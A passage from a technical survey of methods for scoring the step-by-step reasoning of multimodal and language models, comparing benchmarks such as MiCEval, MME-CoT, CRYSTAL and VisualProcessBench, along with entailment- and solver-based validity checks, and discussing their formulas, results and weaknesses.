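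A model can also see something correctly and then write a chain that conflicts with what it saw. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) tests this with pairs of images that differ in several places. GLM-4.5V scored 92.5% for detecting the differences but only 58.3% for how well its reasoning matched them. The benchmark calls the second measure faithfulness, but it measures whether the steps fit the images, not what produced the answer.

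### Separate labels for descriptions and inferences

MiCEval, a framework by Zhou and colleagues, distinguishes description steps, such as "The bowl holds three apples and two pears", from reasoning steps, such as "So there are five pieces of fruit". The table shows what human annotators recorded for each kind.

| Label | Description step | Reasoning step |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Correct, partially correct or incorrect | Correct or incorrect |
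| Relevance | Whether the description helps to answer the question | Whether the inference helps to answer the question |
| Informativeness | No label | Whether the inference adds something new |
| Error type | The kind of mistake about the image | The kind of mistake in the logic |

"Four apples and two pears" would probably count as partially correct, because the number of pears is right. The "partially correct" label isn't available for reasoning steps.

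The dataset contains 903 answers with 2,889 steps in total. Zhou and colleagues divided it into a normal part and a hard part. Only 185 of the 457 hard answers were correct throughout.

To score a new chain, a judge model rates each quality from 0 to 10. MiCEval then combines the ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, using geometric means. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product:

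description step = √(accuracy × relevance)

reasoning step = ∛(logical correctness × relevance × informativeness)

whole chain = ⁿ√(score of step 1 × … × score of step n)

A low rating reduces a geometric mean more than it would reduce an ordinary average, and a single 0 makes the whole chain score 0. The formula for reasoning steps can also give the same score to steps with very different faults. A valid and relevant step that only repeats an earlier one might get ratings of 1, 1 and 0.2, while a relevant and informative step that doesn't follow from its premises might get 0.2, 1 and 1. Both steps would score 0.58. Measuring validity therefore requires keeping the rating for logical correctness as well as the combined score.

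The score has two versions. In the first, another model classifies each step as a description or an inference, and the judge applies the matching criteria. Zhou and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which classified 87% of steps correctly on the hard answers. The second version avoids classification errors by applying both sets of criteria to every step and taking the geometric mean of the two results. But the judge then has to rate how accurately inference steps such as "3 + 2 = 5" describe the image, which makes little sense.

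### Agreement with human labels

The table gives the Somers' D correlation with human labels for four judge models. The first two result columns give the same judges' scores without MiCEval.

| Judge | Whole chain at once | Step by step | MiCEval, criteria by step type | MiCEval, both sets of criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.208 | 0.257 | 0.265 | 0.284 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 0.130 | 0.169 | 0.273 | 0.277 |
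| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.176 | 0.075 | 0.186 | 0.194 |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 0.080 | 0.140 | 0.121 | 0.129 |

The best result, 0.284, is still low. For telling fully correct answers from faulty ones, it is equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.64.

Much of GPT-4o's improvement came from grading each step instead of the whole chain, which raised D from 0.208 to 0.257. The framework added another 0.027. On the hard answers, however, it lowered GPT-4o's D slightly, from 0.282 with plain step-by-step grading to 0.272. MiniCPM-V-2.6, a much smaller model, gained far more and almost matched GPT-4o. The separate criteria may be most useful for a judge that would not otherwise apply them, although LLaVA, the weakest judge, did better with plain step-by-step grading.

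Older automatic metrics did worse. CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, had a D of 0.060, and *ReCEval*, which is designed for text, had a D of 0.040.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the scores could pick a good answer from several candidates. With MiCEval, GPT-4o and MiniCPM-V-2.6 both succeeded on 81% of 70 questions. CLIP succeeded on 70%, so the task was probably fairly easy, which may be why these results look much better than the correlations. GPT-4o succeeded on 77% with plain step-by-step grading, so MiCEval added three successes, 57 instead of 54.

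When the judges assigned labels instead of scores, GPT-4o was right 73% of the time about whether a hard answer was correct throughout. Calling every hard answer faulty would have been right 60% of the time. GPT-4o was about as accurate at judging whether image descriptions were correct (63%) as it was at judging inferences (65%).

### One bad step in a long chain

Averaging can hide a serious error if the chain is long enough. With step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the geometric mean is 0.55. With nine steps at 0.9 and one at 0.2, it is 0.77. Human raters label both chains as failing overall, and each contains one bad step, but only the shorter one would fall below a pass mark of 0.7.

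The next table compares four ways of combining these scores. It includes two chains with no bad steps, one of them graded by a more cautious judge.

| Step scores | Geometric mean | Ordinary average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two at 0.9, one at 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Nine at 0.9, one at 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Ten at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Ten at 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.75 |

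The geometric mean ranks the long chain with a bad step above a chain with ten acceptable steps. Using the product instead would penalise length, because it falls with every extra step. Only the minimum separates the first two chains from the last two. The effect matters less in MiCEval's own data, where answers average about three steps, than it would for the longer chains that newer models write.

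The minimum also has a weakness, because a single misjudged step can decide the score, and a longer chain gives the judge more chances to make such a mistake. *VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of combining scores from a process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps. It used the combined scores to choose the best of eight solutions from InternVL2.5-8B, a small multimodal model. Without selection, the model's overall score across seven benchmarks was 32.8. Choosing by the average step score raised this to 41.1, compared with 40.4 for the minimum and 35.9 for the maximum. The maximum did worst because most solutions had a step near the start with a score close to 1.

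Averaging the step scores worked slightly better than taking the minimum for choosing among candidates, but reporting the lowest score and the step that received it is better for finding errors.

### Errors carried over from earlier steps

MiCEval's annotators, like *Hard2Verify*'s, marked a reasoning step as incorrect if it followed from an earlier false step, so the label doesn't distinguish invalid reasoning from valid reasoning based on a false premise. The table applies this rule to the two chains about the fruit.

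| Chain | Step | Valid? | True? | MiCEval label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscounted | There are four apples and two pears | No inference to check | No | Partially correct (probably) |
| Miscounted | So there are six pieces of fruit | Yes | No | Incorrect |
| Miscounted | Eating one leaves five | Yes | No | Incorrect |
| Added wrongly | There are three apples and two pears | No inference to check | Yes | Correct |
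| Added wrongly | So there are six pieces of fruit | No | No | Incorrect |
| Added wrongly | Eating one leaves five | Yes | No | Incorrect |

The reasoning steps get identical labels, although the first chain contains no bad inference. If a model often misreads images, its reasoning will therefore look weak under this rule, even if every conclusion follows from its reading of the image. The rule is reasonable for flagging every false statement, but a low rate of correct reasoning steps is not clear evidence of poor logic.

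One way around the problem is to check the descriptions separately. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) split chains into perception steps and reasoning steps and had judge models compare the perception steps with the image, without a reference solution. If a step didn't match the image, the model that wrote the chain rewrote that step. This lowered the share of unsupported perception steps without reducing final-answer accuracy. They also discuss the case in which a model describes the image correctly throughout but gets the answer wrong.

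The Reasoning Process Tree Score (RPTS) goes further by judging each inference only from its own premises. *RPTS* (Wang and Zang, 2026) uses GPT-4 to rewrite a chain so that every step lists its premises and its conclusion. The steps then form a tree whose leaves are clues from the image and the text. A conclusion drawn directly from a clue has a height of 1, a conclusion drawn from that conclusion has a height of 2, and so on.

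The method scores a conclusion drawn from an image by how close its meaning is to the annotated truth. For other steps, GPT-4 rates the logic from 0 to 1, given only the premises and the conclusion. If the rating is below 0.5, GPT-4 rates the step again with all the text clues and earlier conclusions as premises. The method multiplies this second rating by 0.8 and uses the result if it is higher than the first rating. A step that cites the wrong premises but follows from something else in the chain can therefore score up to 0.8, which allows for incomplete or careless wording.

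The final score is a weighted average of the step scores s:

RPTS = Σ (w × s) / Σ w, with w = λ^|f − h|

Here h is the height of the step, f is the height with the most weight, and λ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance from f. Wang and Zang mainly use f = 1 and λ = 0.9. The three steps about the fruit would then have weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81. If the miscounted chain gets step scores of 0.2, 1 and 1, its RPTS is (0.2 + 0.9 + 0.81)/2.71 = 0.70. If the chain with the bad addition gets 1, 0.2 and 1, its RPTS is 0.73.

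Those totals are too close to be very informative, but with λ set to 0, only the steps at height f count. The miscounted chain then scores 0.2 at height 1 and 1 at the other two heights. The chain with the bad addition scores 1, 0.2 and 1. These scores therefore locate the error and distinguish the misreading from the bad inference, which the MiCEval labels for the reasoning steps cannot do.

Wang and Zang tested the method on 390 cases with 374 images. Each case gives clues in pictures and text, and the model has to agree or disagree with a statement. The two answers are equally common, so guessing would be right about half the time. To remove lucky answers, they counted a correct answer only if its chain had an RPTS of at least 0.5. On the English version, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%, but LLaVA-NeXT 7B's fell from 62% to 32%.

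The effect of the filter depends on how the steps are weighted. For InternVL2-26B, correct answers with a low RPTS made up 10.3% of cases when every step counted equally and 18.2% when λ was 0.2 and the first steps counted most. Published rates of "right answers for wrong reasons" are therefore comparable only if the settings match.

Every model scored lower on conclusions from images than on conclusions from text. GPT-4o averaged 0.72 on images and 0.88 on text, and Llama 3.2 90B averaged 0.58 and 0.79. Wang and Zang take this as evidence that models, especially open ones, are poor at extracting what they need from images. But part of the gap could come from the scoring, since a similarity measure grades the image conclusions and GPT-4 grades the rest. On a sample of 200 inferences, GPT-4's ratings differed from human ratings by 0.095 on average.

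An inference can get a high score without matching a reference solution, but a visual observation must match the annotated truth. A chain that solves the problem using a detail that isn't in the annotations could therefore lose points at its first step.

### Comparing a chain with key steps

*MME-CoT* has reference steps both for describing the image and for reasoning about it. Of its 1,130 questions, 837 require reasoning and 293 mainly test perception. For the reasoning questions, annotators used drafts by GPT-4o to help them list 3,865 key steps, of which 2,667 are conclusions and 1,198 are descriptions of the image. They were supposed to include only steps necessary for the correct answer.

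GPT-4o then compares each chain with these steps and calculates two scores. Recall is the share of key steps that appear in the chain. Precision is the share of the chain's own descriptions and inferences that are correct, leaving out background information. The overall quality score is F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the fruit question has four key steps: there are three apples, there are two pears, this makes five pieces, and four remain. A model writes, "There are five pieces of fruit in the bowl. Eating one leaves four." Both steps are correct, so precision is 1, but they cover only two of the four key steps, so recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

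The benchmark reduces this problem in two ways. Annotators have to list every method of solving a question, and recall is calculated using the method that best fits the chain. If they had listed counting all the fruit at once as a second method, the chain would score 1. A step that is absent from the reference can also count towards precision if GPT-4o judges it logically correct or true to the image. A correct chain using a method that no annotator thought of can therefore have perfect precision, but it will still have lower recall.

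| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 | 92.0 | 49.3 | 64.2 |
| GPT-4o | 85.4 | 51.2 | 64.0 |
| QVQ-72B | 80.2 | 50.5 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 77.3 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 50.9 | 22.2 | 30.9 |

Even the best models covered only about half the key steps. Kimi k1.5's narrow lead over GPT-4o is not meaningful, because Kimi's score comes from a sample of only 150 questions. GPT-4o also helped write the references and graded its own chains, so the biases of judge models may have raised its score.

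QVQ-72B and a similar model, Virgo-72B, had higher final-answer accuracy than GPT-4o but lower recall. *MME-CoT* suggests that this is because they sometimes reach correct answers while skipping intermediate steps. However, the differences are small, at most 1.2 points in accuracy and 2.0 in recall, and the same pattern could also appear if the references leave out some correct routes.

The separate results for descriptions and inferences are also hard to interpret. GPT-4o's precision was 73.3 for descriptions and 81.4 for inferences, but its overall precision was 85.4, higher than both. Pooling the same steps couldn't produce that result, so the scores must have been averaged in some other way. These figures can't establish whether GPT-4o was better at describing images or at drawing inferences.

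The relevance scores also need careful interpretation because the benchmark rescales them to widen the differences between models. If r is the actual share of relevant steps, the reported rate is (r − 0.8)/0.2. A reported rate of 50% therefore means 90% of the steps were relevant.

*Seeing is Not Reasoning* (2025), a benchmark about physical situations, also measures step accuracy and coverage of key steps, and adds a separate score for reasoning along several paths.

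### References written by models

In *Beyond Final Answers*, Barrios and Jin (2026) had models write most of their references. Their benchmark, CRYSTAL, has 6,372 questions, with an average of 11.6 reference steps each. Four open models from different developers receive the image, the question and the correct answer, and each writes a list of steps. A program groups steps with similar meanings and keeps one from each group. A fifth model checks the list, and then a human annotator checks that the visual claims are true and that the steps lead to the answer. If a list fails either check, the process starts again.

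Another program scores a chain by comparing the model's steps with the reference steps using vector similarity. It pairs each step with at most one reference step and accepts only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.35. Precision is the share of the model's steps that have a match, recall is the share of reference steps that have one, and Match F1 combines the two.

One question asks which way a dog is moving. The six reference steps include a person walking the dog across the street, the dog's head pointing right, motion blur and the direction of the leash. A model could answer convincingly with "The dog's head points to the right, so it is moving from left to right." This answer, split into two steps, would have a precision of 1 but a recall of 2/6, giving a Match F1 of 0.5.

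The table gives the results for some of the 20 models tested. It also includes a version of InternVL3.5-4B that Barrios and Jin trained using the benchmark's method.

| Model | Final-answer accuracy | Match F1 | Precision | Recall | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.0% | 0.612 | 0.925 | 0.479 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 55.6% | 0.773 | 0.978 | 0.669 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.0% | 0.673 | 0.701 | 0.765 | 17.1 |
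| GPT-5.2 Instant | 47.4% | 0.564 | 0.974 | 0.416 | 4.6 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 37.6% | 0.432 | 0.895 | 0.325 | 3.8 |
| InternVL3.5-4B, trained | 45.8% | 0.833 | 0.903 | 0.811 | 9.5 |

Nineteen of the 20 models had higher precision than recall. Barrios and Jin call this "cherry-picking" and argue that the models leave out genuine parts of the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a recall of 0.765, which they say shows that high coverage is possible.

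Much of the difference may just come from how many steps the models wrote. Each step can match only one reference step, so a model that writes 5.3 steps can cover only about half of an average reference, even if every step matches. The published prompt for the reference writers gave 15 to 20 items as typical, while the tested models were instructed to write enough steps to make the answer evident "without filler". GPT-5 may have lost recall by following that instruction well. Gemini's longer lists covered more of the reference, but this doesn't show that the extra steps were necessary.

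The trained version of InternVL3.5-4B shows the same problem. Its training rewarded similarity to reference steps, and its chains grew from an average of 3.8 steps to 9.5. It then had a higher Match F1 than any of the 20 original models, including GPT-5, but its final-answer accuracy was still 12 points below GPT-5's. A high score can therefore come from learning the style and length of the references.

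Unlike the first graph-based rewards, this step reward can't score a wrong answer above a correct one. A correct answer gets 0.65 + 0.35 × F1, while a wrong answer gets 0.3 × 0.35 × F1, which is at most 0.105. Combined with a two-stage training schedule, the step reward raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy from 39.9% to 47.5%, compared with 44.3% when only the answer was rewarded. Without the schedule, the step reward reached only 41.4%, so it doesn't explain the gain by itself.

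The matching is also rather lenient. Barrios and Jin had one person label 100 pairs of steps, including many borderline cases. The program agreed with the person on 84 pairs and accepted the other 16, which the person had rejected. It accepted 53 pairs in total, so about 30% of its matches were wrong by this standard. The rate would probably be lower in normal use, but these errors all inflate the scores.

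Barrios and Jin measure the order of the steps as well. They take the longest run of matched steps that keeps the reference order, allowing for gaps, and divide its length by the number of matches. If four matched steps appear in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, three of them can stay in place, so the ratio is 0.75. The ordered score is

Ordered F1 = Match F1 × (0.7 + 0.3 × order ratio),

so this chain would keep 92.5% of its Match F1. GPT-5-mini's order ratio was 0.56, which reduced its score from 0.773 to 0.670.

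The paper interprets such ratios as a failure to organise reasoning coherently. But independent observations can often be made in any order. A chain about the dog could mention the leash before the head and be just as logical. A fairer test would penalise a step only if it came before something it depended on. Barrios and Jin acknowledge that their score does not model these dependencies.

They also acknowledge that the references may not contain every valid path. CRYSTAL handles this less well than *MME-CoT* because it combines the four models' steps into one list instead of keeping separate solutions. If the models solved a problem in different ways, the list could mix steps from several routes, and a complete solution by one route would miss steps from the others. CRYSTAL also has no other way to count an unmatched step as correct, so a new but valid route lowers precision as well as recall.

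### Human labels for every step

A benchmark can accept any route to the answer by having people judge the steps that models write. VisualProcessBench, from the *VisualPRM* study, contains 2,866 solutions to maths and other academic questions with images. Annotators saw the correct answer and labelled 26,950 steps: 16,585 as correct, 7,691 as incorrect and 2,674 as neutral because they contained no reasoning or added nothing. The labels don't show whether an incorrect step misread the image or drew a bad inference.

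The work took 13 people three days, which comes to about 690 steps per person per day, or roughly 40 seconds per step in an eight-hour day. Wang and colleagues reviewed about 10% of the solutions and returned any batch in which they found mistakes, but some subtle errors probably remain.

The benchmark tests whether judges can find all the incorrect steps, not just the first. It uses macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps. Random guessing scores 50, and approving every step would score about 41. GPT-4o scored 60.3, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 62.3, and Wang and colleagues' own 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.0. InternVL2.5-8B scored 48.0 because it approved most steps. Its F1 was 76.8 for correct steps but only 19.2 for incorrect ones.

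Judges do better when the errors are artificial. For *MPBench*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o insert mistakes into correct solutions to science, maths and commonsense questions. On an equivalent measure, GPT-4o scored 74.4 at finding all the incorrect steps, 14 points more than on VisualProcessBench. The two benchmarks use different questions, so the origin of the errors may not explain the whole gap. GPT-4o also wrote the errors, but this probably gave it little advantage, since Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.9.

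Specialised models have made little progress on VisualProcessBench since then. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports a score of 62.23 for its new method, almost the same as the best scores from 2025, and 59.79 for a standard process reward model trained on the same data. The paper describes its overall score as micro-F1, which may not be the measure used for the 2025 scores. If it counts both labels in the usual way, micro-F1 equals accuracy, and approving every step would score 68.3. A fair comparison between the 2025 and 2026 scores would require recomputing them with the same formula.

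### What chains about images can and cannot do

Writing a chain helps with some kinds of questions about images and lowers performance on others. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with chains on 12 kinds of task. Chains improved average performance by 6.1% in maths, 4.9% in questions about several images and 2.9% in science. They lowered it by 4.8% in counting objects, 4.6% in locating objects and 3.3% in questions that need outside knowledge. On logical and algorithmic puzzles, larger models tended to benefit, while smaller ones often did worse.

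*MME-CoT* found a similar pattern on its perception questions. InternVL2.5-8B answered 64.2% of them correctly when it gave only an answer and 57.3% when it wrote a chain first. Judging perception from a written chain may therefore underestimate how well a model can see, because writing the chain can make the answer worse.

Jin and colleagues also tried to measure seeing and inferring separately. They used the model o4-mini to turn intermediate steps of maths and logic problems into small visual and textual questions. The visual questions required reasoning about the picture, such as judging whether two shapes were similar, while the textual ones could be solved without it, such as solving an equation derived from a diagram. Models did about 20% worse on the visual questions, and their performance on these correlated more strongly with their performance on the full problems.

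This is good evidence that models struggle with the visual part in particular, but the size of the gap is less certain. The two sets of questions may also differ in difficulty for other reasons, and a manual check found errors in 7% of the maths questions and 11.5% of the logic ones. The visual questions also combine perception with inference. A model that fails to identify two triangles as similar may have misread the angles or failed to apply the definition of similarity.

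Jin and colleagues divided each chain into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 look for doubts about the reasoning and about the image. Doubts about the reasoning became more common until the middle of the chain and then declined, while doubts about the image declined from the start, a pattern that gives the study its title. A model may therefore correct some of its other mistakes but keep an early misreading of the image.

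When the researchers then covered important parts of some images, the models expressed more doubt but seldom declined to answer. In one example, o3 zoomed in on the covered area, concluded that the image did not contain enough information and refused to answer. A score that rewards only steps towards a known answer would give that chain little credit, even though its conclusion was sound.

The study appeared in June 2026 but used older models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Even the GPT-5 models tested on CRYSTAL now have stronger successors. GPT-5 answered 58% of CRYSTAL's questions correctly and GPT-5.2 Instant answered 47%, so newer models have higher scores to beat on MathVision and the other question sets CRYSTAL draws on. Their recall will be harder to compare because it depends heavily on how many steps the prompt encourages them to write.

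## Checking whether each step follows from the earlier ones

The scores covered so far don't isolate validity, meaning whether a step follows from its premises. Several other methods test validity directly. The looser ones work on ordinary prose but are unreliable. The stricter ones can reliably check formulas, but the prose has to be translated into formulas first.

### Entailment models

The first automatic tests, from 2022 and 2023, used natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model reads two pieces of text and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, based two of their 18 scores on such a model. One score compares each step with the earlier steps, and the other compares it with the sentences of the question:

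score = 1 − highest probability of contradiction in any pair

These scores measure only whether a step contradicts earlier ones. The step "Canberra is the capital" would score close to 1 after "Sydney and Canberra are both in Australia" because the two don't contradict each other, even though the step doesn't follow. Comparing sentences in pairs also misses contradictions that involve three statements. For example, "every egg from Monday is brown", "this egg is from Monday" and "this egg is white" cannot all be true, but any two of them can.

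*ReCEval* adds a test that splits a step into premises and a conclusion, then uses an NLI model to estimate the probability that the premises entail the conclusion. In one example, a model wrote that the moon is a kind of moon and Earth is a kind of planet, so both are planets. That step should score low. The whole chain gets the score of its lowest-scoring step.

The support test uses only premises inside the same step. The method compares a step with earlier ones only to find contradictions, one statement at a time. In the duck-egg problem, the step "So there are 10 eggs for sale" has no premises of its own. Detecting the error requires combining the number of eggs laid with the number used, which neither test does.

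The looser measure in *ReCEval* is the extent to which the premises help a trained language model to predict the conclusion:

information = log p(conclusion, given the premises) − log p(conclusion)

If the premises raise the probability from 0.01 to 0.08, the score is 3 bits. The score allows for missing premises, but it measures association more than validity. A sentence about Sydney and Canberra probably makes "Canberra is the capital" easier to predict, so the invalid argument could score well.

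The table gives the Somers' D correlations that *ReCEval* reports for both methods. One row covers errors planted in chains of scientific facts, and the other two cover logic errors that experts found in model-generated chains.

| Error | ROSCOE's contradiction scores | ReCEval's correctness scores |
|---|---|---|
| Planted unsupported claim | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Planted negation | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Logic error, GSM8K | 0.22 | 0.25 |
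| Logic error, DROP | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Even these figures somewhat overstate how well the methods work, because the table shows only the best of each method's several scores for each kind of error. SocREval's judge reached 0.76 for logic errors on GSM8K, perhaps partly by solving the problems itself. Entailment scores are now mainly of historical interest, since a current judge model can read all the earlier steps together.

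### Hiding the later steps

A judge that sees the whole chain can be misled by later steps. Suppose a model writes "x = 5" without deriving it, then substitutes 5 into the equation and finds that it fits. A judge that has read the substitution may accept "x = 5", although nothing before that step supports it. A wrong final answer can also make a valid early step look suspicious. Do and colleagues avoid both problems by showing the judge only the question, the earlier steps and the step it is grading.

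Seven judge models evaluated 100 solutions to GSM8K problems and 100 to competition problems (MATH). The table gives agreement with human labels as macro F1. Coherence, as defined in the paper, is the property closest to validity.

| Property and dataset | Seven judges, whole chain | Seven judges, earlier steps only | GPT-4o, whole chain | GPT-4o, earlier steps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, GSM8K | 0.625 | 0.726 | 0.745 | 0.788 |
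| Correctness, MATH | 0.685 | 0.761 | 0.798 | 0.820 |
| Coherence, GSM8K | 0.674 | 0.701 | 0.759 | 0.772 |
| Coherence, MATH | 0.631 | 0.667 | 0.695 | 0.696 |

Hiding the later steps helped much more with correctness than with coherence. Excluding Phi-3.5-mini, the weakest judge, the average gain on coherence is only 0.01 to 0.02. The baseline also seems to have graded all the steps of a chain together, so some of the improvement may come from grading them one at a time. The method is still worth using because it only requires changing the prompt and calling the judge more often, but it doesn't make a judge good at recognising invalid steps.

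Do and colleagues also used the method to choose training data. From 159,000 solutions written by Gemini, they selected 1,000 in which the judge found every step relevant and coherent. The comparison was s1K, an earlier selection from the same pool based on difficulty, diversity and quality. Training on the new selection instead of s1K raised the final-answer accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model from 30.0% to 36.7%, and that of an 8-billion-parameter model from 18.9% to 24.4%. These percentages fit the 2024 AIME, which has 30 questions, so the larger model's gain is about two questions.

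The share of coherent solutions also rose, from 46.7% to 53.3% for the larger model and from 40.0% to 41.1% for the smaller one. This increase is weaker evidence of better reasoning because the same method selected the training data and graded the results.

### Linking each step to its premises

Much of the earlier reasoning may be irrelevant to the current step. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) first have a model list the earlier steps that each step relies on. The list should contain everything needed to verify the step and nothing more. A judge then grades the step given only those premises.

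Suppose a chain for the duck-egg problem has these three steps:

1. Janet uses 3 + 4 = 7 eggs.
2. That leaves 16 − 7 = 10 eggs for sale.
3. She earns 10 × $2 = $20.

The judge checks each step for mathematical errors and for consistency with its premises. Step 2 fails. Step 3 passes, but it depends on step 2, so a program labels it an "accumulation error", meaning a valid step with a false premise. *Hard2Verify* and MiCEval would mark step 3 as wrong.

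GPT-4o found 94% of the premises in GSM8K chains and 90% in MATH chains. However, 14% of the steps it listed as premises in GSM8K and 31% in MATH were not premises. An unnecessary premise does less harm than a missing one, because a missing premise can make a valid step look unsupported.

The next table shows how often two judges labelled steps correctly in GSM8K chains with wrong final answers.

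| Kind of step | GPT-4o, all earlier steps | GPT-4o, premises only | Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | Llama 3.1 70B, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.8% | 94.2% | 96.8% | 88.8% |
| Has its own error | 48.2% | 55.1% | 60.9% | 75.3% |
| Inherits an error | 13.2% | 44.9% | 12.0% | 57.5% |

The largest gains are for inherited errors, which the program finds by following the links between steps, whereas the judge in the baseline had to identify them unaided. On steps with their own errors, GPT-4o improved by only 7 points and still got 45% wrong.

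The narrower view also caused false alarms. On MATH chains with correct answers, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.8% for GPT-4o and from 90.6% to 51.0% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Premise linking therefore needs a fairly strong judge.

The reference labels came from another model, o1-preview. In a check of 71 samples, Mukherjee and colleagues found problems with 4 of the premise labels and 5 of the error labels, so differences of a few points may not mean much. Planted errors were again easier to find than natural ones. GPT-4o scored 86.7% on GSM8K chains with planted errors and 65.2% on chains with natural errors.

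### Translating steps into logic

A solver can replace the judge's opinion with a calculation if the steps are in a formal language. The usual choice is first-order logic, which has names for things, predicates for their properties and relations, and symbols for "and" (∧), "if … then" (→) and "for all" (∀). The argument about Canberra becomes:

Premise: InAustralia(sydney) ∧ InAustralia(canberra)

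Conclusion: Capital(canberra)

The solver looks for a case in which the premise is true and the conclusion is false. This is one:

| City | InAustralia | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | True | True |
| Canberra | True | False |

The argument is invalid because such a case exists. It doesn't matter that Canberra really is the capital, because the solver uses only the information in the formulas.

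The argument about Sydney has two premises:

Premise 1: ParliamentIn(sydney)

Premise 2: ∀x (ParliamentIn(x) → Capital(x))

Conclusion: Capital(sydney)

Here the solver finds no counterexample, so the argument is valid. The solver has no way to know that the first premise is false.

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to whole chains. A language model translates each step into logic, and the solver Z3 checks whether the step follows from the statements accepted so far or contradicts them. If the step does neither, the model looks for missing premises in the question, the source documents or common sense. A step fails if it contradicts earlier statements, if the model can't find premises that support it, or if the model can't translate it.

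In one example, Charlie was born in 2005, and a step in the chain is that he is at most 18 in 2023. This doesn't follow from his birth year alone, so the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. The step then follows, since 2023 − 2005 = 18.

The false claim "Charlie is at most 15" doesn't contradict this premise, although the paper says it does. The premise sets only an upper limit, so an age of 14 would satisfy both statements. The solver should report that the claim doesn't follow, not that it is inconsistent. A contradiction would require another premise that sets a minimum age above 15.

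### Unstated premises

Almost all the chains that passed needed added premises. Without them, 3.3% of chains passed on ProofWriter (questions about sets of facts and rules), 2.9% on BioASQ (biomedicine) and 0.6% on SARA (tax law). The next table gives the results with added premises. The last column is calculated from the published totals.

| Dataset | Chains that passed | Right answers among chains that passed | Right answers among the rest |
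|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

Feng and colleagues describe the test as a strong predictor of correct answers. This is true on ProofWriter, but on BioASQ the difference is only about 4 points. These figures also don't show how often the verdict on a step is right. Many failures may come from translation problems or missing premises, so a failed check is weak evidence of bad reasoning.

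Adding premises can also make an argument pass when it should fail. For the argument about Canberra, the model could add "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as common knowledge. The premise is true and the conclusion now follows, but the original reason still doesn't support the conclusion. A user should therefore read the added premises and treat any that restate the conclusion as a sign of a gap in the original argument.

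An optional check asks a judge model whether the added premises are acceptable. The judge accepted 84% of the common-sense premises on SARA, 91% on ProofWriter and 93% on BioASQ, but rated only 77–81% of them as necessary. This check makes the method depend on a judge model again, although judging one short premise should be easier than judging a whole chain.

When models revised their chains using the solver's feedback, the pass rate rose to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on SARA. Final-answer accuracy changed by less than 2 points on each. The revised chains may have had fewer gaps, or they may just have been easier to translate.

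### Checking steps as the model writes them

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, run the solver during generation, so that a model can replace a bad step before building on it. Each step has separate places for the facts it uses, its unstated assumptions and its conclusion. The score combines two parts:

score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

Fidelity is 1 if the facts come from the problem, the assumptions are acceptable and none of them conflict, and 0 otherwise. The check for conflicts matters because any conclusion follows from contradictory premises. Verification is 1 if the conclusion follows from the premises, 0 if they refute it or the translation is malformed, and a value α between 0 and 1 if the result is undecided. If the score is too low, the model rewrites the step.

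The partial credit, α, is meant for steps that are too hard for the solver. But the published rules have no separate category for steps that the premises neither prove nor refute, so the argument about Canberra would apparently earn α even though the solver can show that it is invalid. With λ and α both at 0.5, the argument would score 0.75 if its facts passed the fidelity check. To measure validity, the score would need to give such steps 0 and reserve partial credit for cases where the solver runs out of time.

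On SARA, the method reduced GPT-4o-mini's share of unverified steps from 32.6% to 10.8%, and final-answer accuracy rose from 60.3% to 73.2%. On LogiQA, a set of logical reading questions, the same model's unverified share fell from 46.3% to 16.1%, but its accuracy also fell, from 61.9% to 54.6%. Gemini 2.5's unverified share on SARA rose from 55.0% to 68.4%.

An unverified step may still be valid. Before the intervention, Gemini 2.5 answered 79.3% of questions correctly on FOLIO, a set of short logical stories, but 75.6% of its steps were unverified. GPT-4o-mini answered fewer questions correctly (69.0%), but only 34.7% of its steps were unverified. Some of the difference in unverified steps could reflect how easily each model's prose translates into logic, so the share of verified steps is a poor way to compare models' reasoning.

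Validity alone is also a weak training reward, because repeating a premise is always valid. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) therefore rewards steps that follow from the problem and add something to the steps already accepted. A model can also get a favourable verdict by giving the solver a trivial problem, so *Sequent-Prover* (2026) accepts a solver result for training only if the formulas are non-trivial and based on the input.

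### Conclusions that are only probable

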